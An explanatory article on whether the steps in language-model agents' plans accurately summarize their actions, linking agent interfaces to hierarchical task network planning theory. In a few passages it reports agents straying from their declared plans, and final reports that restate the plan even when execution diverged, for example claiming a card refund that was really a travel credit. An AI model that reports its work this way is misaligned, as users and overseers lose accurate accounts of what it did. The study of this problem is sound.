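# Whether High-Level Steps in Language-Model Plans Summarize Their Sub-Steps

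## Agent plans with several levels of detail

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model only produces text, and software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into a click, a command or a file edit and returns the result to the model. According to OpenAI's undated help page *ChatGPT agent*, the product of that name navigates websites, fills in forms, edits spreadsheets and runs terminal commands. It sees web pages through screenshots, usually works for 5 to 30 minutes on a task, and asks the user to confirm high-impact actions.

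Many agents also write a plan as a short list in ordinary language, such as "find the cheapest flight, fill in the passenger details, pay". The interface shows this list while the clicks and keystrokes run underneath it or in a side panel, and the user reads it as an account of what the agent will do or has done. That account is accurate only if each line summarizes the actions that belong to it, which a common design does nothing to enforce.

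### Planning, then acting in a loop

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a thought, picks an action and receives an observation. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes an agent prompt that follows it. At each turn the model writes its next thought, the name of a tool and the tool's arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the record of everything so far, which the model can read at the next turn. Several of the tools in that prompt only retrieve information, such as a list of objects or the current state, while a separate tool acts. A plan line that begins with "check" can leave a trace only through the tools that retrieve information.

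*LUMOS* (2026) describes a Windows desktop agent that takes one action at a time so that its model does not invent a long script for a screen it has not yet seen. The model must output a single action, such as a click, a key press or some typed text, and then look at the screen again. The agent therefore carries out "Draft an email" as a series of small operations on visible buttons and text fields, without calling a mail program in the background.

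In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement called Plan+ReAct. The model writes a plan for the task, and the scaffold passes it to the same step-by-step loop that would have run without one. The model can read the plan when it chooses its next action but doesn't have to follow it. Oota and colleagues use the term "declaration–execution gap" for a mismatch between the plan and what the model then does, and they found one in more than half of the runs on three of their four benchmarks. In their alternative, the model declares which of four kinds of plan it wants, and ordinary code then runs the task in that form. The code enforces that structure, but it can't by itself ensure that the wording of a step accurately describes the actions under it.

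Agents also change their plans while carrying them out. In the web agents tested in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a model judges after each step whether the page now shows the step's intended result. If a step keeps failing, the agent either continues from the last step that worked or discards the plan and writes another. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *Plover* that many agents replan without telling the user. Their own system, which operates graphical interfaces, lets the planner rewrite only the pending steps and shows each correction to the user as a proposal. An agent that replans silently may no longer be following the plan the user approved.

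### Steps, actions and what connects them

An *action* is something the agent does directly in its environment, such as a click, a command, or a file edit. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of actions and what the agent observed after each. A *high-level step*, or subgoal, is a general step that stands for several more detailed steps or actions. Aghzal and colleagues write a plan as a list of subgoals, P = [g₁, g₂, …, gₙ], and pair each subgoal gᵢ with a segment of trajectory, τᵢ = (observation, action, observation, …), in which the agent tries to satisfy it.

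The number of actions that one line of a plan covers varies widely. On 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that runs on live websites, Aghzal and colleagues report an average of 3.04 subgoals and 7.08 actions for plans derived from human annotations, and 5.51 subgoals and 11.94 actions for plans that a model wrote in plain language. Both work out to a little over two actions per line. Lines in coding agents' plans cover far more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports medians of six planned items and 59 actions in recorded sessions of real developers using coding agents, or about ten actions per line.

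The *decomposition* of a high-level step is the set of sub-steps given for it. A sub-step may itself be general and have its own sub-steps, so a plan can have three or four layers before it reaches individual actions such as clicks. *Refinement consistency* is the property that the sub-steps of a high-level step together do what the step states. Older planning research treats this property formally, especially in hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, where people supply the rules for breaking tasks down. A language model writes its steps and sub-steps as prose, so someone has to check them for refinement consistency.

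An *explanation level* is one layer of this hierarchy, shown to a user to describe what the agent will do or has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels in Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works with a browser, code and files. They are the proposed plan steps, a text description of each action, a summary that replaces a group of actions when the user collapses a step, and a final answer.

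### Why the interface shows the top level

The usual argument for hiding the actions is that people can't read them all. In an early 2026 Hacker News thread, Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained why the coding agent had begun to condense its display. He said that at launch it ran unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained of too much output. The remedy is progressive disclosure, which shows a short view by default and reveals the detail when the user presses a key. Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists a key that reveals detailed tool usage, and Snowflake's *CoCo CLI keyboard shortcuts* describes a default "Compact" mode that shows a summary of operations.

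Design researchers mostly agree that interfaces should limit the detail users see. *Plover* puts summaries up front and detailed logs in a drawer, arguing that raw traces would take users too much mental effort. Drawing on earlier work, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) similarly recommends giving an overview, keeping every step traceable to its actions, and showing detail sparingly because users have limited attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that interfaces show the decisions that need a human and leave out the micro-decisions. Researchers agree less about who wants which level of detail. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people building agent prototypes wanted a fuller picture for themselves but supposed that end users might prefer only the names of actions and no plan. This is the developers' guess about end users, and it conflicts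 with the common practice of showing the plan first.

Several of Cherny's readers raised a sharper objection. They wanted to see the names of the files the agent was reading, without the full log, so that they could interrupt if it opened a wrong file in the first few seconds. The condensed view gave only a count ("Read 4 files"), which was accurate but left out the names they needed. One reader asked what anyone could do with the number.

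Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found some evidence that a tidy account of an agent's process can mislead. They gave twelve participants three different summaries of finished agent runs and asked whether the agent's answer was right. Participants found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which showed the process most directly, and those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group was small and the tasks were question-answering. Reading the detailed trace did not always prevent mistakes either. In an earlier session with another twelve participants, one participant read in the trace that three items had been added to an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

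*When Should Users Check?* (2025) recommends grouping actions into larger chunks so that users can scan the run and look closer only where something seems suspicious. This works when users can spot a bad chunk from its summary, but a false summary usually looks like a true one.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to cancel a travel booking and refund the money to a card. The agent shows three steps: check that the booking is refundable, cancel it, and refund the card. It then opens the booking, presses Cancel, and accepts the site's default refund. Pressing Cancel also cancels a hotel linked to the booking, and the default refund is a travel credit.

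| Step shown to the user | What the agent did | How the step stands |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the booking is refundable | No check: it opened the booking page, which does not show the refund terms | No action behind it |
| Cancel the booking | Pressed Cancel, which cancelled the booking and the linked hotel | True, but omits the hotel |
| Refund the card | Accepted the default refund, a travel credit | False |

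The agent never opened the page with the refund terms, so it did not check that the booking was refundable. A checker that paired the three steps with the three actions in order would miss this. It would match "check that the booking is refundable" with opening the booking, which a person would also do on the way to checking. If the terms had been on the booking page, the case would be less clear, because the trajectory would contain the terms but not show whether the model had considered them.

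"Cancel the booking" meets the definition of refinement consistency, since the action does what the step states. But the lost hotel is a *side effect*, a change that the actions cause but the high-level step doesn't mention. Every summary leaves things out, and some omissions are harmless, such as where the button was on the page, but the user would have wanted to decide about the hotel. So a step can be consistent with its actions and still explain them poorly, and the definition alone doesn't settle which omissions matter.

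The step "Refund the card" corresponds to an action in the right part of the task. A user who opened the detailed view would see a click on the refund page. The activity feed in *Plover* condenses clicks and typing into short descriptions that stress the agent's intent, and such a feed might well describe this click as "refunding the card". That would state the click's purpose correctly even though the travel company still had the money.

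### Three relations that can hold or fail separately

The booking example mixes up three comparisons that are better kept apart, because each can come out differently and each needs different evidence.

A reader can compare a plan's steps with their written sub-steps before the agent acts, because both are in the plan. Suppose the agent had written "open the refund page" and "accept the default option" as sub-steps of "refund the card." If the site's default doesn't refund the card, the plan is already wrong, but a reader would have to know the default to see that. Often the plan has no proper decomposition to inspect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents tend to write a task list early, framed around the user's request, and a prose plan after reading the code, framed around the next few edits. The two overlapped only weakly, so treating the prose plan as the sub-steps of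 the task list would be a guess.

*Stated steps and executed actions.* Suppose the sub-steps had been right (choose "original payment method", then confirm). The agent could still have clicked through the default. Oota and colleagues use *plan adherence* for the extent to which the executed actions complete the steps of the declared plan. They score it separately from plan quality, which is whether the plan suits the task and the environment. An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully. It can also abandon a bad plan and do the right thing, which helps the user but lowers its adherence score. Comparing the plan with the executed actions requires the trajectory and, if the agent has replanned, a decision about which version of the plan counts.

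*Executed actions and the report written afterwards.* When the work is over, the agent usually sends the user a report of what it did. In the booking case, an honest report would be "I cancelled the booking, which also cancelled your hotel, and the site issued a travel credit". This report would be accurate even though the plan had failed. The agent might instead put its three planned steps into the past tense, and the report would then be wrong wherever the plan was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in their coding sessions that reports were biased towards the plan when the execution had departed from it.

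Their study also explains why an agent's stated plan and final self-report are checked against the log of tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, whereas the scaffold records the log as the calls happen. The log can be incomplete, though. In the booking case, it would contain a click on Cancel but would show the hotel only if a later screen happened to display it. Some people with reason to check the log also can't see it. According to OpenAI's help page, conversations with its agent appear in the Compliance API logs available to business customers, but individual agent actions do not. A company auditing the booking from those logs could read the agent's messages but would have no clicks to compare them with.

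## What refinement guarantees in hierarchical task network planning

HTN planning specifies, before anything runs, exactly how a high-level step relates to its sub-steps. It extends classical planning, in which a planner receives a description of the world, a list of actions and a goal state, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An HTN planner receives a task and rules for breaking tasks into smaller ones. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) lists communication with users at several levels of abstraction among the motives for adding the hierarchy, and Bercher (2019), in *Hybrid Planning*, gives the same reason for using a hierarchy in an assistant that helps people set up a home theatre.

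### Tasks, methods and the two solution conditions

Most theoretical work on HTN planning builds on a definition from 2011 by Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*. A planning problem has six parts, P = (L, C, O, M, c₀, s₀):

- L is a set of state variables, facts that are either true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment.
- O is the set of names of *primitive tasks*, the HTN term for actions. Each action o has a precondition prec(o), which must hold before it, and two lists of effects: add(o), the facts it makes true, and del(o), the facts it makes false.
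- C is the set of names of *compound tasks*, the HTN term for high-level steps.
- M is the set of *methods*. A method is a pair (c, tn), which permits the planner to replace the compound task c with the tasks in tn.
- c₀ is the initial task, and s₀ is the initial state.

The tn in a method is a task network, a collection of tasks with a partial order that specifies which tasks must come before others. Each task has an identifier as well as a name, because a name such as "click" can occur several times in one plan.

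The invented travel booking example fits this form. It has four actions and an initial state containing two facts, "booking active" and "hotel active".

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Cancel | booking active | refund due | booking active, hotel active |
| Choose original payment method | refund due | card chosen | nothing |
| Confirm refund | refund due, card chosen | card refunded | refund due |
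| Accept default refund | refund due | credit issued | refund due |

Three methods are enough for a sensible plan. The first replaces the initial task, "cancel and refund", with "cancel the booking" followed by "refund the card". The second replaces "cancel the booking" with "press Cancel". The third replaces "refund the card" with "choose original payment method" followed by "confirm refund".

To decompose a compound task, the planner deletes it and puts a copy of the method's tasks in its place. Whatever had to come before or after the deleted task must now come before or after all of its replacements. When every method's tasks form a sequence, this amounts to replacing a symbol in a string. *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020) gives the rule that the method (c, ω′) turns ω c ω″ into ω ω′ ω″.

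A task network is a solution if it is executable and the planner can reach it from c₀ by applying methods from M. A network is executable if it contains only actions and they can run from the initial state in some permitted order o₁, …, oₙ. For each action oᵢ, prec(oᵢ) must be a subset of the state sᵢ₋₁, and the next state is sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(oᵢ)) ∪ add(oᵢ).

For the booking, the planner gets there in three replacements:

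1. cancel and refund
2. cancel the booking; refund the card
3. press Cancel; refund the card
4. press Cancel; choose original payment method; confirm refund

When the actions run, pressing Cancel leaves only "refund due", and choosing the payment method adds "card chosen". Confirming leaves "card chosen" and "card refunded", so both conditions hold.

Geier and Bercher require at least one permitted order to work, even if others would fail. Bercher, Höller and colleagues, in *More than a Name?* (2016), consider this impractical because finding the order that works can be a hard problem, so they require every permitted order to work.

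### Every action has a parent

The reachability condition lets a user trace every action in a finished plan back to the initial task. Suppose the planner records each replacement in a tree whose root is the initial task. Each time the planner applies a method, it attaches the method's tasks as children of the task they replace. Nothing else adds a node, so every node except the root has exactly one parent. The planner stops when all the leaves are actions.

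Every action in the plan therefore descends from the initial task through a chain of compound tasks, and that chain explains why the action is there. For example, the plan includes pressing Cancel in order to cancel the booking, which is in turn part of the task "cancel and refund". Every compound task in the tree also has children that match a method in M written for a task of that name. Geier and Bercher call such a tree a valid decomposition tree, and they prove that one exists for a task network exactly when the planner can derive that network from the initial task.

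The decomposition tree can also explain the plan at different levels of detail. The tasks along any cut across the tree cover every action exactly once. A language-model agent's short list of steps doesn't guarantee this, because the agent can click on things that fall under none of the steps.

The tree does not guarantee that the actions can run. A method could put "confirm refund" before "press Cancel" and the tree would still be valid, so the definition needs its second condition. Whether the actions can run is judged against the table of actions. If the modeller had forgotten to record that pressing Cancel also ends the hotel reservation, the same plan would count as a solution and the user would still lose the hotel.

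Two common variants weaken the link between steps and actions. One lets the planner insert actions that no method introduced. It addresses an old complaint about HTN planning, which Geier and Bercher quote, that an agent limited to its methods copes badly with situations the methods' writer did not anticipate. An inserted action has no parent task, so the high-level steps no longer account for the whole plan.

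The other variant permits empty methods, which replace a compound task with nothing. Geier and Bercher rule these out, but later definitions allow them, including the one Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) use in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*. They found empty methods in 16 of the 35 domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition (13 of 24 totally ordered and 3 of 11 partially ordered). Empty methods are convenient when the work may already be done, but they also let "check that the booking is refundable" appear in a valid plan with no action under it, as in the invented example.

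### A compound task is only a name

If the method for "refund the card" is replaced with a bad one that reduces the task to the single action "accept default refund", the planner derives "press Cancel; accept default refund". Pressing Cancel makes a refund due, which is the only precondition of the second action, and the final state is "credit issued". The plan is reachable and executable, so it is a solution. Its tree places "accept default refund" under "refund the card", as M specifies, even though no money has gone back to the card.

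Neither condition catches this because neither looks at what "refund the card" means. In standard HTN planning, as Bercher and colleagues put it, compound tasks are "just names". Preconditions and effects belong to actions only. The definitions use the name of a compound task for one purpose, to test whether a method applies to it. Write "feed the cat" for "refund the card" in the methods, everywhere it occurs, and the planner will produce the same action sequences as before, with the same proof that each is a valid refinement. (Some researchers have for this reason given compound tasks preconditions and effects of their own.)

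A modeller can rule out this plan by adding a goal, which Geier and Bercher point out can be written as the precondition of an artificial last action. If that action requires "card refunded", the plan that ends in travel credit is no longer executable. Adding a goal still doesn't ensure that each high-level step matches its sub-steps. Suppose the method for "cancel the booking" pressed Cancel and also sent the money back to the card, while the method for "refund the card" only printed a receipt. The goal would hold at the end, but a user who stopped the agent after "cancel the booking" would be wrong to think that no money had moved.

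A more principled reply is that a compound task means whatever its methods permit. Some HTN domains work this way. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) describes a transport problem in which the hierarchy alone keeps track of where each truck is, with no state variable for location. The actions in that model make no sense without the methods, so it would be odd to say that a method misdescribes them. This is a good way to define a task for a planning researcher, but a user who reads "refund the card" has never seen the methods and takes the words in their ordinary sense. In a domain like the truck example, the state also contains no fact that anyone could check the label against.

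### Plan verification

An auditor may have only a plan's actions, without the tree. Plan verification is then the problem of deciding whether the tasks can be decomposed and ordered to match a given executable sequence of actions. The equivalent check in classical planning is easy, because a checker only has to go through the actions in order, confirm each precondition, and see whether the goal holds at the end. An HTN checker must also find a derivation of the sequence from the tasks.

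Take a small case in which the log records only the kind of each action. "Update the booking" expands, in no fixed order, into "correct the name" and "change the date". Correcting the name takes click, type, click. For the date there are two methods, click, click, type (enter it by hand) and click, click, click (pick it from a calendar). The log reads:

click, click, type, click, click, type

With the calendar method, the two tasks would produce five clicks and one "type". The log has four clicks and two "type" entries, so the checker can discard that method. It still has to decide which three of the six entries belong to the name, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Entries 1 to 3 match the date task, but assigning them to it leaves click, click, type for the name, which needs click, type, click. Four splits do work, including one that gives entries 1, 3 and 4 to the name and 2, 5 and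 6 to the date. The log therefore passes verification, but the opening click could belong to either step.

A computer can easily handle two interleaved tasks, and real logs usually record what the agent clicked on, which removes many of the ties. Verification becomes hard when many tasks interleave and the same actions recur. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that it is then NP-complete, even with only two kinds of action, no preconditions or effects, and nothing left to decompose. NP-complete means that a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. They also show that verification without compound tasks takes time polynomial in the size of the input, as long as the number of tasks that can overlap has a fixed limit.

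Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, had already proved that verification is NP-complete for problems with compound tasks where no method fixes any order, no method leads back to itself, and decomposition is only two levels deep. Their proof turns a known hard problem, finding a small set of points in a graph that touches every edge, into a verification problem. The actions in that construction have no preconditions that could fail, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing methods and assigning actions to tasks.

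Verification is much easier when every method puts its sub-steps in a fixed sequence. Behnke and colleagues show that it then becomes the same problem as parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, which takes polynomial time. In the small case above, if the agent must finish one task before starting the other, the answer is immediately no, because neither order fits the log. An agent's numbered list is in this easier class if the agent actually finishes each step before it begins the next.

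The planner can also spare the checker this search by outputting its derivation. Höller and colleagues proposed an HTN track at the International Planning Competition that would require each planner to output its decompositions along with its actions. To be useful, the derivation has to specify which action in the sequence each leaf of the tree represents. Behnke and colleagues prove that matching leaves to actions can be NP-complete even when the decompositions are known, if several actions share a name.

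Practical domains usually have methods with placeholders, such as "refund booking X to card Y". Checkers mostly fill in all the placeholders first, which can produce an enormous set of methods. Lauer and colleagues showed that verifying plans directly against the unfilled methods is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This is true even when the order of sub-steps is fixed. Forbidding empty methods makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is easier.

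None of this computation evaluates the wording of a step. A perfect verifier given the bad refund method and the sequence "press Cancel; accept default refund" will correctly accept the plan.

### A planner that writes its own methods

HTN planning therefore guarantees that a plan agrees with M, and the value of that guarantee depends on who wrote M and how carefully. Höller and colleagues insisted that all planners in their competition use the same methods. They argued that if each planner used its own methods, the contest would measure the ingenuity of the modellers, and each planner would be solving a different problem.

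A language model that writes "refund the card" and then writes sub-steps for it is like a planner that invents its own methods as it goes, without anyone approving them. Verifying the plan against methods recovered from the model's output would be uninformative, because for any sequence of actions, one can write a single method that expands the initial task into that sequence, whatever the task is called. Behnke and colleagues use a one-method problem of this kind in one of their proofs because it automatically meets the reachability condition, leaving only executability to check.

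The model has learned from a great deal of text by people who know how refunds work, so many of its decompositions may well be sound, but someone has to measure how often they are. Reachability in HTN planning needs no measuring, because the planner cannot produce a plan that lacks it. A developer could regain this guarantee by making the model choose from a library of methods that people have written and reviewed. The system would then inherit the library's mistakes and the familiar problem of situations that its writers did not anticipate.

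## Giving high-level steps preconditions and effects

Standard HTN planning accepts the bad refund method because it gives "refund the card" no meaning of its own. A modeller can supply one by giving the compound task a precondition ("refund due") and an effect ("card refunded"), as they would for an action. Planning researchers have worked with such entries since at least 1990. The entry alone doesn't rule out the travel-credit method, so a rule has to limit which methods a modeller can attach to the task. Bercher and colleagues call such rules *legality criteria*, and their 2016 survey compares the ones that other researchers had proposed.

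Most of the planners in the survey combine HTN planning with an older technique that records *causal links*. A causal link connects a step that supplies a fact to a later step that needs it, and no other step may undo that fact in between. A precondition is *unprotected* if no causal link leads to it. If a precondition inside a method is unprotected, something outside the method usually has to provide it.

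### The "move" example

The survey illustrates the idea with a compound task, "move", and one method for it, "pick" followed by "place".

| Task | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move (compound) | object at its start | object at its destination | object at its start |
| Pick (action) | object at its start, hand open | holding the object | object at its start, hand open |
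| Place (action) | holding the object | object at its destination, hand open | holding the object |

Every fact in the entry for "move" also appears in the actions below it. "Pick" requires the object to be at its starting location and removes it from there, and "place" puts it at the destination. A causal link from "pick" to "place" protects the condition "holding the object".

But "pick" also needs an open hand, which the entry for "move" leaves out. When the hand is closed, "move" appears ready to run, but its method can't start. Bercher and colleagues nevertheless note that the example satisfies all the criteria they discuss. The gap is easy to overlook because "place" reopens the hand, so a robot can make ten moves in a row without encountering it.

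### The legality criteria

*Downward compatibility* is the weakest criterion, and checking it only requires comparing lists. Each precondition of the compound task must appear as an unprotected precondition of some step in the method, and each effect of the task must appear as an effect of some step. For "refund the card", the method "choose original payment method, confirm refund" passes. The method "accept default refund", which standard HTN planning allows, fails because none of its steps makes "card refunded" true.

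Without the test, the plans a planner finds can also depend on the order in which it works. When the planner of Bercher and colleagues replaces a compound task, it must transfer each of the task's causal links to a matching sub-step. If a method has no matching sub-step, the planner can apply the method before it adds the link but not afterwards.

Downward compatibility doesn't require an effect to last once it appears. Suppose the site has another action, "convert refund to credit", which requires "card refunded" to be true, then makes it false and makes "credit issued" true. A method that chooses the original payment method, confirms the refund and then converts it to credit is still downward compatible because "confirm refund" has the right effect, even though the customer ends up with a travel credit. Likewise, a compound task with two effects can have a downward-compatible method in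 which each effect holds at some moment but both never hold at once.

Biundo and Schattenberg proposed a much stronger criterion in 2001, which Bercher and colleagues extend to methods whose steps have no fixed order. The method must be downward compatible, and any step that can come first must have all the compound task's preconditions among its own. There must also be at least one state where the compound task's preconditions hold and the steps can run in any permitted order, and running them from every such state must leave all the compound task's effects in place.

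The conversion method fails this test, and "choose, confirm" passes. The method for "move" passes too, because the test skips any state in which the steps can't run, including those where the hand is closed. The rule about first steps also excludes some sensible methods. For example, a refund method that begins with "open the refund page" fails if anyone can open that page, even when no refund is due.

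A subtler gap appears when a method contains another compound task, because the test then uses only the effects the modeller declared for the inner task. Suppose the refund method ends with a compound task "send receipt", declared to make "receipt sent" true. If the method for "send receipt" also converts the refund to credit, each method is legal on its own, but together they leave no money on the card. Bercher and colleagues conclude more generally that even under this criterion, the effects of a compound task need not all hold in a single state.

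Yang's criterion, from 1990, works on the order of the steps:

- For each effect of the compound task, some step must produce it, and any step that undoes it must come earlier.
- For each precondition, some step must need it, and any step that could produce it must come later.
- If a step could destroy a fact before another step needs it, a third step must restore the fact in between.

The conversion method fails the first condition, and the method that begins by opening the refund page passes. However, a method can pass Yang's test and still be unable to run by itself. Suppose a site accepts refund requests only while its support desk is closed and confirms them only while the desk is open. "Request" and "confirm" then can't run back to back from any starting state, so a method with only these two steps fails Biundo and Schattenberg's test. It can still pass Yang's because another task in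 the plan might open the desk between them. The survey gives an example with the same structure.

Young, Pollack and Moore thought Yang's criterion was too strict. Their 1994 alternative, in the form Bercher and colleagues give it, requires downward compatibility and a chain of causal links from the compound task's preconditions to its effects. "Choose, confirm" passes because "refund due" lets the agent choose the payment method, which lets it confirm the refund, which puts the money on the card. A method that looks up the refund's status and then tops up the card from the user's own savings fails because the refund contributes nothing to the payment. It fails even in a crude model that counts any payment to the card as "card refunded", though it satisfies every other criterion. But the conversion method satisfies Young and colleagues' criterion, so theirs isn't simply a stronger version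 of the others.

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook gives one more rule. Some step must produce each of the compound task's effects, no later step may undo it, and the compound task must list any precondition that the method doesn't supply. Under this rule, "move" would have to list the open hand, so the survey's remark that "move" satisfies every criterion can only apply to the four criteria the survey defines formally.

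Bercher and colleagues set this rule aside because it can block a usable method when a task has two methods with different conditions. If a customer can get a refund online, which needs a working website, or by telephone, which needs an open phone line, "refund the card" would have to list both conditions. Neither method uses both, so neither would be downward compatible, and a planner would rule out the online refund whenever the phone line was closed.

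Applied to five methods for "refund the card", the criteria give these results:

| Method | Downward compatible | Biundo and Schattenberg | Yang | Young and colleagues | Russell and Norvig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose original payment method, confirm refund | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Accept default refund | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Choose, confirm, convert to credit | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
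| Open refund page, choose, confirm | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Look up refund status, top up card from savings | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

These criteria all require the declared effects to come from somewhere in the method, but none requires the entry to list the method's other effects, so a modeller needs another tool to catch side effects. For example, if the entry for "cancel the booking" has the effects "refund due" and "booking no longer active", then "press Cancel" satisfies every criterion even though it also ends the hotel reservation.

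### How much the declarations add

Declaring preconditions and effects is optional under the four formal criteria, and a modeller who declares none has little to satisfy. Bercher and colleagues use this to show that any standard HTN problem fits their richer formalism. They wrap each action in a new compound task that has no declared preconditions or effects and whose only method is that action. Every method in the rewritten problem meets all four criteria, and the problem has the same solutions as before. Planning with preconditions and effects on compound tasks therefore remains undecidable in general, and plan verification remains NP-complete.

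Bercher and colleagues have published an erratum to Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, which wrongly stated that a plan can be checked in polynomial time when the problem has no compound tasks. That check is NP-complete, and they give the correction in a 2022 follow-up, *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning*. The 2016 paper had attributed the polynomial time to the rule that every permitted order of the steps must be executable, so that explanation fails too. The erratum doesn't affect the definitions of the criteria.

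The entries still have practical uses, such as explaining why a plan includes an action. In a method by Seegebarth and colleagues that the survey describes, a planner justifies an action by showing either that it supplies something another action needs or that it belongs to the decomposition of a compound task. Without entries for compound tasks, an action can only supply other actions, so the planner would explain pressing Cancel by the needs of "choose original payment method". With entries, it can explain that pressing Cancel makes a refund due, which "refund the card" needs. This explanation is shorter and stays at the level the user reads, but it is only as good as the entry. The entry for "move" would never yield an explanation that mentions the hand.

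### Inferring effects from the methods

A planner can also work in the opposite direction and compute what a compound task does from its methods, without any declaration. Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, define several kinds of inferred preconditions and effects for domains in which every method puts its steps in a fixed sequence. For a compound task c, let E(c) be the set of states from which at least one refinement of c can run to the end. Let Rₛ(c) be the set of states in which such runs can end when they start in s. Then:

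- The *mandatory preconditions* are the facts true in every state in E(c).
- The *guaranteed positive effects* are the facts true in every end state, less the mandatory preconditions.
- The *guaranteed negative effects* are the facts false in every end state.
- The *possible effects* are the facts that at least one run changes from false to true, or from true to false.

Their example is a truck task, "get to C". The truck can drive there directly from A or B, or go to one of those places first. Being at C is a guaranteed effect, because every route ends there. The task has no mandatory precondition, because no single starting place is necessary. Being at A and being at B are each sufficient preconditions, because either one ensures that some route is available.

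"No longer at A" is only a possible effect because the definition covers every combination of facts, including the impossible one where the truck is at A and B at once. If the truck drives from B in that state, "at A" stays true.

Suppose "refund the card" has both original methods, one that sends money to the card and one that accepts a travel credit. Its mandatory precondition is "refund due". "Card refunded" and "credit issued" are possible effects, but neither is guaranteed. The only guaranteed effect is that a refund is no longer due, so going by its methods, "refund the card" means "use up the refund". If the modeller deletes the card method, "credit issued" becomes a guaranteed effect and "card refunded" is no longer possible. Anyone comparing the list of effects with the step's name would notice the mismatch.

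The inferred list also includes "hotel no longer active", which is a guaranteed effect of "cancel the booking" because "Press Cancel" is the only method for that step. None of the legality criteria would have revealed this effect. The inference still depends on a correct table of actions.

The exact sets are hard to compute. To check whether "card refunded" is a guaranteed effect, the algorithm uses a planner to search for a way to carry out "refund the card" that ends with the card not refunded. If no such way exists from any starting state, and at least one way of carrying out the step does refund the card, the effect is guaranteed. Each check is itself a planning problem, and Olz and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete when the methods have no recursion or only restricted forms of it, and EXPTIME-complete in general.

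They therefore also give an approximation that ignores the preconditions of actions and runs in polynomial time. It considers one fact at a time and drops every action that doesn't change that fact. The remaining actions show which ones could be the last to change it. For "card refunded", the credit method has no actions left, so it has a refinement that never changes the fact, and the effect can't be guaranteed. Because the approximation includes refinements that could never run, it can miss guaranteed effects and overstate possible ones.

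Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, measured how much this loses. They took 26 domains from the 2020 and 2023 planning competitions and, in nearly all of them, analysed only the first and usually smallest problem. Even with a limit of 15 days per problem, they obtained complete exact results for the compound tasks of only 16 domains. The results for those were:

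- The approximation found all the mandatory preconditions of compound tasks, and all their guaranteed negative effects.
- It found 63.67% of their guaranteed positive effects. In some domains it found nearly all, while in the elevator, entertainment and one of the Minecraft domains it found hardly any.
- It listed 2,784 possible positive effects where the exact figure was 2,182.

The approximation therefore tends to miss facts that a step makes true, the kind of effect that a label like "refund the card" describes. It is not known whether this pattern holds for larger problems, because the exact sets are infeasible to compute there. Olz and colleagues could check growth in size for only one domain.

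The exact figures also suggest a limit on how much a high-level step can mean, since in almost all the domains only a small share of a compound task's possible effects were guaranteed. In a bartending domain, a compound task had on average about 15 facts it might make true and about 2 it always made true. The elevator domain averaged 4.45 possible and exactly 1 guaranteed, and a puzzle about switching lamps had 2 possible and none guaranteed.

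These figures probably overstate how vague tasks are in use, because the definition of a possible effect covers every starting state, while someone watching a real run knows the current one. Allowing many by-products is also not a flaw in a task. Still, the name of a compound task in these domains usually specifies one or two facts, and the choice of method determines the rest.

Olz and Bercher (2022), in *On the Efficient Inference of Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, extend the approximation to domains where steps have no fixed order, but they warn that the inferred preconditions and effects hold only if no other task runs during the refinement. For example, an agent might start a second errand between choosing the payment method and confirming the refund, and that errand might reset the choice. "Refund the card" would then lose an effect that its methods guarantee when they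 run without interruption.

### Plans that still contain high-level steps

Once compound tasks have preconditions and effects, a planner can simulate "cancel the booking, refund the card" as if both steps were actions. If the simulation reaches the goal, the plan counts as an abstract solution. Researchers have asked since the 1980s when such a solution can be trusted, and they distinguish two properties.

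A domain has the *upward solution property* if every problem that has a detailed solution also has an abstract one. A planner that finds no abstract solution can then stop without searching for a detailed one. A domain has the *downward refinement property* if every abstract solution can be refined into a detailed one. A planner can then commit to an abstract solution without having to go back and choose another.

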